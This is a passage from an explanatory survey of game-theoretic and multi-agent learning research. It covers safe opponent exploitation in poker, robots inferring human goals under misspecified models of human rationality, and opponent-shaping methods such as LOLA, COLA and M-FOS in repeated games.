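| Best 0.2-safe strategy | 5/15 | 8/15 | 2/15 | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| Restricted Nash response, p = 0.75 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

The best 0.2-safe strategy earns twice as much as the simple compromise because it plays less scissors, which loses to this opponent, and more rock, which breaks even.

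Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly takes too much computation in a large game. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found an indirect way, the restricted Nash response. The agent solves a modified game that begins with a hidden coin toss. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise it can play as it likes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), which describes the same construction, specifies that only the opponent sees the result of the toss. The agent therefore needs one strategy that does well in both cases. An unrestricted opponent will do as much damage as it can, so the solution maximises

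p × (gain if the model is right) − (1 − p) × (worst-case loss)

No other strategy with the same worst-case loss can earn more against the model, because it would then score higher on this formula. When p is 0, the agent plays the equilibrium, and when p is 1, it plays a best response to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a p of 0.75 gives the last row of the table. The simple compromise would earn half as much for the same risk.

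Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player that always folds loses 750. For each of seven poker programs, they computed an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response with a worst-case loss of about 100. They played each strategy against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. The results for four of the seven illustrate the pattern.

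| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average against all eight | Restricted Nash: against that program | Restricted Nash: average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best responses earned a great deal from the program they modelled and usually lost to the others. The near-equilibrium program beat A60, a weak player, by 93, yet all six best responses to other programs lost to A60. The restricted responses gave up much of the profit from A60 and A80, but mostly won against the programs they were not built for. But averaged over all eight opponents, the near-equilibrium program earned 56, about as much as most of the restricted responses. Restricted responses are therefore mainly worthwhile if the agent has some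 reason to expect the opponent it has modelled, or can choose between several responses as it plays.

The researchers also tested a player of the second kind. It had four restricted responses and learned during a 1,000-hand match which one to use. It earned more than the near-equilibrium program did against two independently written programs that it had no model of. A similar player that chose among best responses did poorly.

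### Trusting a model only where there is data

With a single p, the agent trusts every part of its model equally. But it may have seen an opponent's opening bets thousands of times and never seen its response to a rare sequence of raises. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this made restricted Nash responses fragile when the model came from limited observations. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the agent easier to exploit and less successful against the real opponent. Even a million games did not help if the opponent had played them against itself, because it never entered many of the situations that the agent would later create.

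The data-biased response sets a separate level of trust in the model for each situation as the player sees it. In one version, trust rises linearly with the number of observations and reaches its maximum at ten. If the maximum is 0.9 and the agent has seen the opponent in a situation three times, the modified game forces the opponent to follow the model there with probability 0.27. Where the agent has no observations, it assumes that the opponent will act in the way that hurts it most.

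Johanson and Bowling tested this against a slightly over-aggressive poker program. Strategies of the kind they used could win at most 28 thousandths of a bet per game from it. Data-biased responses avoided the losses that restricted Nash responses had suffered with little data, and they still worked when the data came from games the opponent had played against itself. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, they gained very little, but they also became only marginally easier to exploit unless the maximum trust was 1. A version that gave the maximum trust after a single observation still performed worse against the real opponent as that maximum rose, because one observation is too few to estimate how often a player takes each action.

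### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A limit of 0.2 points a round still allows a loss of 200 points over 1,000 rounds. An opponent could play rock half the time until the agent responds with more paper, then switch to scissors. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies how to prevent this. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the aim as trying to exploit the opponent while guaranteeing the agent at least the value of the game on average.

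This guarantee rules out any attempt to exploit an opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Equilibrium play averages zero whatever the opponent does, so the agent never builds up an expected gain to risk. It can't risk lucky wins either, because it would then average less than zero against an opponent that exploited the gamble. If the game had a fourth move that always lost a point, the agent would gain a point from the opponent's mistake each time the opponent played it, and could afterwards risk up to that point without breaking the guarantee.

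Such methods require a known equilibrium, which limits where they work. Jeary and Turrini report successes in small two-player zero-sum games, but not in no-limit Texas hold'em, where successful programs compute their strategies for a simplified version of the game. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the traditional standard is too strict for large games, because the strategies that programs can compute there may be exploitable anyway. They propose adaptation safety, a standard that accounts for this.

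### Checking a policy against recorded games

A cooperative agent can sometimes test a policy before using it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) combines a list of teammate types with the Seldonian framework, in which a designer specifies unacceptable behaviour and how sure the algorithm must be of avoiding it. The algorithm starts with several candidate policies and a record of games the agent played with its teammates under older policies. It returns the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the designer's requirement, or "No Solution" if none does.

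The algorithm estimates how a candidate would have done in a recorded game by reweighting the game. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would take it with probability 0.8, that step multiplies the game's weight by 1.6. After 25 such steps the weight is about 127,000, so a few games can dominate the estimate. To reduce this noise, the algorithm predicts each result from the teammate types that best fit the data and uses the weights only to correct the prediction. It then calculates a lower limit for the candidate's true average at the required confidence level.

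The types affect only the prediction, and on average the correction removes any error in that prediction. A wrong list of types can therefore make the estimates noisier and increase the data the algorithm needs, but the guarantee still holds. This is a considerable advantage over HBA, whose plans depend directly on the types.

Larger tasks required more data. In a small coordination game with ten situations, the algorithm found an acceptable policy about a quarter of the time from 20 recorded games, and never chose an unacceptable one. A method that chose the policy with the highest estimated reward made an unacceptable choice 10% to 25% of the time. In a two-player version of blackjack with 8,192 combinations of situation and action, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 games to begin choosing policies. In level-based foraging, with over 31,000 combinations, it returned a policy about 75%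 of the time after 10,000 games.

The foraging result came from a statistical formula that assumes the estimates roughly follow a bell curve. A stricter formula without this assumption returned a policy slightly less often. The check may also have added little in foraging when data was plentiful, because the simpler method stopped choosing unacceptable policies once it had 5,000 games. A foraging policy was acceptable if it earned enough reward, so the two methods selected policies by much the same criterion.

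The guarantee holds only if the teammates keep behaving as they did in the recorded games and don't react to the agent's new policy, so it doesn't cover a partner like the one in the joint project, who cooperates more with an agent that regularly joins.

### When there is no safe fallback

An agent that rejects its model needs another way to choose its actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest building a new hypothesis or playing a maximin strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In a two-player zero-sum game, maximin is the same as equilibrium play, so the agent gives up only the gains from exploiting its opponent's mistakes. In other games it can give up much more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin strategy is to defect, which guarantees at least 1 point a round. An agent that rejects a correct model of tit-for-tat and starts defecting loses the 3 points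 a round it was earning from cooperation.

In many cooperative tasks, the worst case doesn't help an agent choose a policy. Suppose two players must both stand next to a food item to collect it. If the partner never helps, every policy earns zero, so a limit on the possible loss excludes none of them. When two people meet in a corridor, either one can guarantee that they pass half the time on average by choosing a side at random, but a shared convention would let them pass every time.

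Robots can sometimes use a physical fallback, such as slowing down or moving away. A drone can keep its distance from a person whose movements it can't predict, but a robot helping that person carry a table has to stay close and keep predicting.

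## What does a robot gain and lose by assuming that people pursue goals?

A robot that helps someone carry a table can predict the person's movements in two ways. With a black-box model, it learns from data which movements tend to follow which, and assumes nothing about why. With a theory-of-mind model, it assumes that the person is pursuing a goal, infers the goal from their behaviour and predicts what someone with that goal would do next. Researchers usually represent the goal as a reward function, a formula that scores actions and their results. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards.

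A mistake about a person's goal matters more when a robot is helping that person than when it only needs to predict what they will do. A self-driving car can predict a human driver well even if it is wrong about what the driver wants. A robot that fetches things for somebody acts on the goal it has inferred, so if it is wrong it could bring the wrong thing.

### Making another driver move over

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), compares these approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car starts behind a car with a simulated human driver. The robot's reward is similar to the driver's, but gives ten times as much weight to moving forward. The robot gets the most reward by moving slightly out of the centre of the lane, so that the driver makes room, and then passing. It therefore has to predict how the driver will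 react.

The driver plans five steps ahead and weighs up five things: distance from the other car, distance from the lane edges, progress, smooth control and staying on the road. The driver also knows what the robot plans to do, as if able to read its mind. The researchers tested four ways of learning to pass this driver:

- **Theory of mind.** The robot has the correct model of how the driver plans and learns only the weights of the five considerations, from recordings of the driver reacting to another car.
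- **Black box trained on recordings.** A neural network learns from the same kind of recordings to predict the driver's moves.
- **Black box trained by interaction.** The robot alternates between training a network and driving with it, and adds each new encounter to the data.
- **Trial and error.** The robot learns a policy with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm mentioned earlier, and has no model of the driver.

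The theory-of-mind robot earned the most and needed the least data. The black box trained by interaction earned almost as much, but it needed about 100 times as much data and passed less smoothly. The black box trained on recordings never learned to pass. Trial and error took several orders of magnitude more data than the black boxes and earned less than the one trained by interaction.

The black box trained on recordings probably failed because it had to predict reactions it had never seen. The recordings showed the driver reacting to a car on various preset paths, and the robot drove differently when it planned with the black box. The theory-of-mind robot could calculate the driver's reaction to a new manoeuvre from the weights it had learned. This is a considerable practical advantage because a designer could train such a robot on recordings of people driving among other people, whereas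 a black box that learns by interaction has to drive near people while its predictions are still poor.

The simulated driver matched the theory-of-mind model exactly, so this result indicates the value of correct knowledge, much like Vidal and Durfee's calculations. The comparison with trial and error also reflects knowledge of cars as well as knowledge of people, because the other robots already had a model of how cars move, while the PPO robot had to learn this too. Choudhury and colleagues tried training the PPO robot on an empty road first, without counting that experience as data, but this didn't help much.

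### Drivers who don't fit the model

The researchers then changed the driver in seven ways without changing the robot's theory-of-mind model, and compared that model with the black box trained by interaction.

| Driver | Difference from the robot's model | Which robot earned more |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Can't see cars in its blind spots | Theory of mind |
| Cautious | Leaves its lane if the robot turns towards that lane | Theory of mind |
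| Protective | Dislikes having cars in its blind spots | Theory of mind |
| Limited control | Can accelerate and turn only half as hard | Theory of mind |
| Sensitive to the sides | Minds cars beside it more than cars behind it | Black box after 900 samples |
| Short-sighted | Plans only one step ahead | Black box after 500 samples |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops if a car is close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

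Some wrong assumptions did little harm because they concerned situations that rarely arose. The robot approached from behind, so it was almost never in the driver's blind spot. Both cars started in the same lane, so the cautious driver never had to react to a car turning into that lane. These assumptions might matter on another road, for example if the robot had to drive beside somebody for a while.

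With the short-sighted driver, which robot did better depended on the amount of data. After about 250 samples, the theory-of-mind robot had settled on a full lane change, while the black-box robot was still hitting the other car. After 2,500, the black-box robot had learned that it could make the driver move over. The theory-of-mind robot was still changing lanes because no choice of weights would make its model plan only one step ahead. With the panicking driver, the theory-of-mind robot barely got around the stopped car, while the black-box robot changed lanes and passed at full speed.

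According to the paper's abstract, black-box methods eventually dominate when enough interaction data is available. In the experiments, this happened with three of the seven altered drivers but not with the original. The black box also needed data from the particular driver it would meet. When the researchers trained both robots on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining, the theory-of-mind robot did better every time, even with the panicking driver.

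All of these results come from one simulated task, and the researchers chose how the drivers differed. Real drivers may differ from a designer's model in more harmful ways, or in several ways at once.

### From choices to rewards

A robot that works for somebody has to find out what that person wants. It usually assumes that people choose according to the formula Fisac and colleagues used to predict their steps, with β as a measure of how reliably they choose the better option. This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality. For two options, A and B, worth r_A and r_B to the person, the formula becomes

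P(A) = e^(βr_A) / (e^(βr_A) + e^(βr_B))

Solving for the difference in value gives

r_A − r_B = (1/β) ln [ P(A) / P(B) ]

Suppose somebody picks A over B 73% of the time. The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so the robot infers that A is worth 1 more than B if it assumes that β is 1, but only 0.1 more if it assumes that β is 10. The robot can't tell from the choices alone which assumption is right, because they depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value.

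Both robots correctly infer that the person prefers A. If fetching A instead of B carries a penalty of 0.5 for the person, perhaps because it takes longer, the robot that assumes β = 1 will still fetch A, but the one that assumes β = 10 will fetch B.

The calculation works only because the person sometimes picks B. Somebody who always chose the better option would pick A every time, whether it was worth 0.1 more or 10 more. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove more generally, in *Human irrationality*, that in some decision problems Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies the reward function completely, while perfectly rational behaviour provides no information about it.

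### When a bias looks like a preference

A wrong β changes only the size of the inferred preference, but other mistakes about how people choose can reverse its direction. Suppose somebody passes a snack kiosk on the way to a restaurant. The robot knows that the kiosk is worth 1 to this person and thinks the restaurant is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The restaurant is actually worth 4, but the person plans only a few steps ahead, so they never consider it and always stop at the kiosk.

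A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 expects the person to stop at the kiosk 73% of the time if the restaurant is worth 0, and 5% if it's worth 4. The table compares how its belief changes with how the belief of a robot that knows the person is short-sighted changes.

| Probability that the restaurant is worth 4 | At first | After one stop | After two stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
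| Robot that knows the person is short-sighted | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The robot with the correct model learns nothing, because this person would stop at the kiosk in either case. The other robot becomes almost certain of something false, and would have done better not to watch. Estimating β from the person's behaviour, as Fisac's robot did, wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody who stops at the kiosk every time looks like someone who chooses very reliably and doesn't care for the restaurant.

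Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. They modelled eight kinds of irrationality, including noisy choice, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance. In 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, a robot watched up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to compare 64 possible reward functions. When the robot had the correct model of the person, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality were more informative than perfect rationality, at least at some strength. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality for everyone, its inferences were far less accurate. This effect was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality, and sometimes left the robot with less accurate beliefs than it started with.

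A driving simulation illustrates how a driver's short-sightedness can help a robot that knows about it. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. The driver had one of four reward functions, all equally likely at first, so a robot that learned nothing about which one it was would have a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Robot's log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 |
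| 5 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.38 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward function, so the robot learned almost nothing. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. A log loss of 0.69 is about what the robot would have after narrowing four possibilities down to two.

A designer doesn't need a perfect model of the irrationality to benefit. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A robot that confused two forms of short-sightedness (ignoring everything beyond a certain number of steps and giving too little weight to later rewards) also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The researchers simulated all of these people because they couldn't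 have been certain of a real person's true reward function, which they needed to check the results.

### Options the person never considered

To calculate how likely a choice was, the robot has to know the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of somebody buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

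The researchers tested such mistakes with routes across grids that contained lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one list, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another list. They measured regret, which is how much less the robot then earned for the person than a robot that knew the person's real options would have. Each row of the table averages 24 cases.

| Who had the best route on their list | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
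|---|---|---|
| Both | Shorter | 0.04 |
| Both | Longer | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | Longer | 0.23 |
| Only the robot | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so these mistakes often did no harm, but one case in the last row had a regret of nearly 25. In that situation, the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. All the other routes on the robot's list were shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that the person preferred longer routes and more lava.

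The first two rows are mirror images because of a symmetry that Freedman and colleagues prove. If a person would choose the same route from list X as from list Y, the reward lost by mistaking X for Y exactly equals the reward gained by mistaking Y for X. A wrong list can increase reward because it sometimes happens to push the robot towards the true reward function. If the two mistakes are equally common, the average regret is zero.

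The researchers suggest that the robot should assume the person considered a long list of options. If the robot's list includes everything the person considered, the serious errors in the last row can't occur. But a long list doesn't help with the peanuts, where the robot went wrong because its list was longer than the shopper's. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal was better. The robot included that route on its list, and the regret was 0.67.

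### How accurate does the model have to be?

No designer will have a perfect model of people, and even a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this and identifies conditions under which a small error can't have that effect.

The negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. No matter how closely the model is required to match the person's behaviour, a hypothetical person can match it that closely in every situation and still mislead the robot so badly that its squared error about the reward is more than half the maximum possible.

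The construction makes the person like a tiny range of actions around each action the robot recorded. Suppose somebody wants a dial set near 0 but also likes a small range of positions next to 1. That range can be so narrow that it hardly affects the person's overall behaviour. But if the robot's only observation falls inside it, the robot will infer that the person wants the dial near 1. The example proves that no unconditional guarantee exists, but it doesn't suggest that such errors are common, because they would require an extraordinary coincidence.

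The positive result limits the average squared error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving D halves the limit. The result rests on two assumptions:

- The recorded behaviour is enough to identify a single true reward function, given a correct model of the person.
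- For both the person and the model, the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters. If we plot it against a parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c.

At the true reward, the model's log loss is D higher than the lowest loss any prediction could achieve. With plenty of data, the robot chooses the reward with the lowest loss under its model, and that loss can be at most D lower than the loss at the true reward. Because the loss curve bends at a rate of at least c, a true reward at distance d from the robot's choice has a loss at least cd²/2 higher. So cd²/2 can't exceed D, which limits d² to 2D/c.

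In the earlier choice between A and B, if A is worth 1 more than B and the person's β is 1.2, the person picks A 77% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 1.2, so its squared error is 0.04. D is about 0.0037, and if the possible differences range from −2 to 2, c is about 0.105. The limit is then 0.07, so the error of 0.04 is within it.

The second assumption can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the curve for going up has two peaks. The assumption also fails for the person at the kiosk, who behaves the same way whatever the restaurant is worth, which makes the curve flat. And a robot that infers the reward with only a small error may still act badly, because some environments greatly magnify small differences between reward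 functions.

In simulated tests with several biases, the error in the reward grew no faster than the limit predicts. The researchers also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate these players and blended it into the robot's model. The robot's error fell as the proportion of the imitation policy rose. This is encouraging, but the blend was certain to end at the policy the robot was trying to interpret, while a designer who corrects one bias at a time has no guarantee of getting closer to how people actually behave.

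### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a goal

A robot might try to avoid all these assumptions by learning from behaviour both what a person wants and how that person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without some further assumption. Suppose somebody always picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. There are at least three explanations:

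- The person prefers chocolate and picks what they like best.
- The person prefers vanilla and picks what they like least.
- The person has no preference and picks chocolate regardless.

All three predict the person's choices perfectly, so more observations of the same choice won't help distinguish them. In general, a planner p takes a reward function R as input and outputs behaviour. The planner stands for everything about how a person turns wishes into actions. For any behaviour and any R, there is a planner that ignores R and returns that behaviour.

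Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits a person's behaviour, as scientists often do, can't distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite. Suppose a planner p, given a reward R, produces the person's behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Giving −R to −p produces the same behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel out. A program describing the reversed pair is barely longer than one describing the original, at least in any ordinary programming language.

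The explanation in which the person wants nothing may even be simpler than the true one, because the true one would have to describe all the person's biases in detail. The researchers argue for this last step but don't prove it.

People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, called normative assumptions, and that a robot would need some too. A robot that buys someone ice cream needs to decide whether that person's reward is R or −R. A car that only has to avoid the person doesn't, because each reward, paired with a suitable assumption about how the person plans, predicts the same movements.

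### Learning the biases from data

The assumption a robot needs can be fairly weak. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to learn how a person plans, then used it to infer what the person wanted. They tried two assumptions. In the first, the robot already knew the person's rewards in 7,000 practice tasks and had to infer them in 1,000 others. In the second, the robot knew none of the rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. It first trained its network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

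The people were again simulated, this time in twelve kinds. Six chose the best action according to their own planning, and the other six planned in the same ways but chose with some randomness. The "tempted" person in the table plans to walk past a small reward to reach a larger one, but gives in on the way. The figures are the reward a robot earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum possible reward.

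| Simulated person | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, starts from near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| Tempted | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 |
| Optimal but noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Tempted and noisy | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 |
| Average of all twelve | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed model. Robots with a fixed model did well when the model was roughly right but sometimes very badly when it wasn't, while robots that learned the biases did reasonably well with everybody. When the researchers removed the initial training on an optimal planner, the average fell from 86% to about 3%. We would expect this from the impossibility argument, because without that training nothing steered the robot away from explanations in which people don't want what they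 pursue.

Much of the remaining loss arose because the network could only approximate planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, the robot earned 98% with the optimal person and 96% with the tempted one. They concluded that the approximation error outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this only for people whose choices aren't noisy. With the optimal but noisy person, the exact planner earned 9%, and its average over all twelve was 72%, below both learning robots. A designer who expects noisy choices would need an exact planner that allows for noise, which the study didn't test.

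Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to reduce the approximation error. The amount of data may be harder to reduce. Each robot learned from 8,000 tasks, and for each task it saw what the person would do in every possible situation. It also relied on the person having the same bias in every task, although real people may plan carefully in one kind of task and carelessly in another.

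## What happens when an agent assumes how the others learn?

A robot that learns somebody's biases relies on those biases staying the same. When the other agent is also learning, an agent can model that learning and try to influence it. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a possible partner.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why an agent might benefit from assuming how the others learn. A naive learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the other player's policy stayed fixed. Two naive learners usually start with random policies, which don't reliably reward cooperation or punish defection, so both learn to defect. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so they stay there, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

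Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, measured this in a version of the game that pays each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, naive learners paired with each other averaged −1.98 each per round, so they defected almost all the time.

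### Looking one learning step ahead

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, has the agent predict the other's next learning step and take its own effect on that step into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' long-run payoffs. A naive learner makes the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction in which changing θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is about to take one naive step, with step size η:

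Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

It therefore tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the other player learns depends on how the agent plays. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant, gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

In the new term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy changes the other agent's learning step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how the other agent's policy changes the agent's payoff.

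The Tandem game, one of the test cases in *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022), has only one parameter per player. The agents choose numbers x and y and receive

V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Each agent gains by raising its own number, but a high total lowers both agents' rewards. Suppose both numbers start at 0.5 and both step sizes are 0.1. The naive gradient for x is 2 − 2(x + y) = 0, so a naive learner doesn't move. For the LOLA term, ∂V₁/∂y = −2(x + y) = −2 and ∂²V₂/∂x∂y = −2, so a LOLA agent adds 0.1 × 0.1 × (−2) × (−2) = 0.04 and moves to 0.54.

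If y stayed at 0.5, this move would lower the agent's payoff from 0 to −0.0016. But a naive learner would respond to the higher total by lowering y by 0.008, which would raise the agent's payoff to 0.015. The agent accepts a small loss because it expects the other agent to lower y.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same update led to cooperation. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, and 81% of the agents learned to play tit-for-tat, compared with 21% of naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the average was −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately, while LOLA agents that could read each other's policy parameters learned to take their own colour about 80% of the time. LOLA agents that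 had to estimate those parameters from behaviour did so about 60% of the time.

### Two agents with the same wrong assumption

A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong. In the Tandem game, each raises its number to 0.54 and expects the other to lower its own. Neither does, so the total reaches 1.08 and each gets −0.086. If they continue, the total settles at 1.25 and each gets −0.31, whereas two naive learners would each have stayed at a payoff of 0.

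The error can do far more harm in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which a driver who goes straight wins 1 from one who swerves, and both lose 100 if they crash. LOLA agents learned to go straight, which worked against most learners because those learners swerved. Against each other, LOLA agents averaged −86. In the variant that Willi and colleagues tested, LOLA crashed when it used the approximation derived above but swerved when it calculated the effect of the other's step exactly, so the wrong assumption was not the only cause.

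Two agents that each assume the other is a LOLA agent are still wrong about each other, because a LOLA agent assumes that the other player is a naive learner, and neither of them does. Moving both agents up another level repeats the error. If the updates approach a limit as the levels increase, the limiting agents are right about each other. The updates may not converge, though. In the Tandem game with step sizes of 1 and a starting total of 1, the updates for successive levels are 0, 4, 12 and 28, and they keep growing.

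Consistent LOLA, or COLA, looks for the end of this chain directly. Willi and colleagues train two neural networks, f₁ and f₂, which take both players' parameters as input and output an update for each player. The training pushes them towards satisfying

f₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

where α is the step size. Each update is then the right one for a player that correctly predicts the other's update. In the Tandem game, we can solve these equations by hand. The table gives the results for a step size of 0.1, with both numbers starting at 0.5.

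| Both agents use | Total where they settle | Payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | 1.25 | −0.31 |
| One consistent pair of updates | 1.17 | −0.20 |
| The best equal choice | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Correct beliefs about each other's learning reduce the damage but don't remove it. Willi and colleagues showed that consistent agents can overreach in this game too, which disproved earlier researchers' suspicion that LOLA does so because it is inconsistent. Each consistent agent still tries to push the other back, knowing that the other is doing the same.

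COLA converged with a wider range of step sizes than LOLA, and with a large step size it was the only method tested that reliably learned to offer a fair split in a bargaining game. In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA learned a noisy policy resembling tit-for-tat when the step size was large, but every method tested, including LOLA, defected when it was small. LOLA's cooperation therefore depends on how large a learning step its designer assumes the other player will take. Both methods also need the other player's payoffs and parameters, which an agent would rarely have outside a simulation.

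### Fast learners and slow learners

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, doesn't need to be given the other player's learning rule. It treats a series of games as one long meta-game, in which each move is a choice of policy for the next ordinary game. The other player learns in its own way after each game. The agent's reward is its total from 100 games in a row, so ordinary reinforcement learning can discover which policies make the other player learn something useful to the agent, without differentiating through anyone's learning step.

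The designer now assumes that the players learn at different speeds. The other player learns between games, while M-FOS's rule for choosing policies changes only after the whole series. In the small games, M-FOS also sees the other player's current policy.

This longer view let M-FOS exploit a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round, while the learner averaged −2.14, less than it would have earned from constant mutual defection. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated. It then switched repeatedly between exploiting this cooperation and simply defecting, and the learner, which took only one step at a time, could not adapt fast enough.

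M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had found that an agent one level above LOLA gained no advantage, which they took as an encouraging sign that LOLA was hard to exploit. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and PPO, and reported the better score for each match. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but when trained with PPO it nearly cooperated with LOLA, and both agents scored about −1.03.

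Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other, averaging −1.01, but only when they started training against naive learners, which Lu and colleagues gradually replaced with another M-FOS agent.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

The schedule works because of what an agent learns from naive partners. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force an unequal split of the gains from cooperation. Take the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector 5 against 0. One of their extortion policies cooperates with the following probabilities:

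| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever its partner does, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the partner's. If the partner always defects, both get 1. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. The partner's best response is therefore to cooperate every time, and a naive learner will move toward cooperating even though the extortioner gets most of the benefit.

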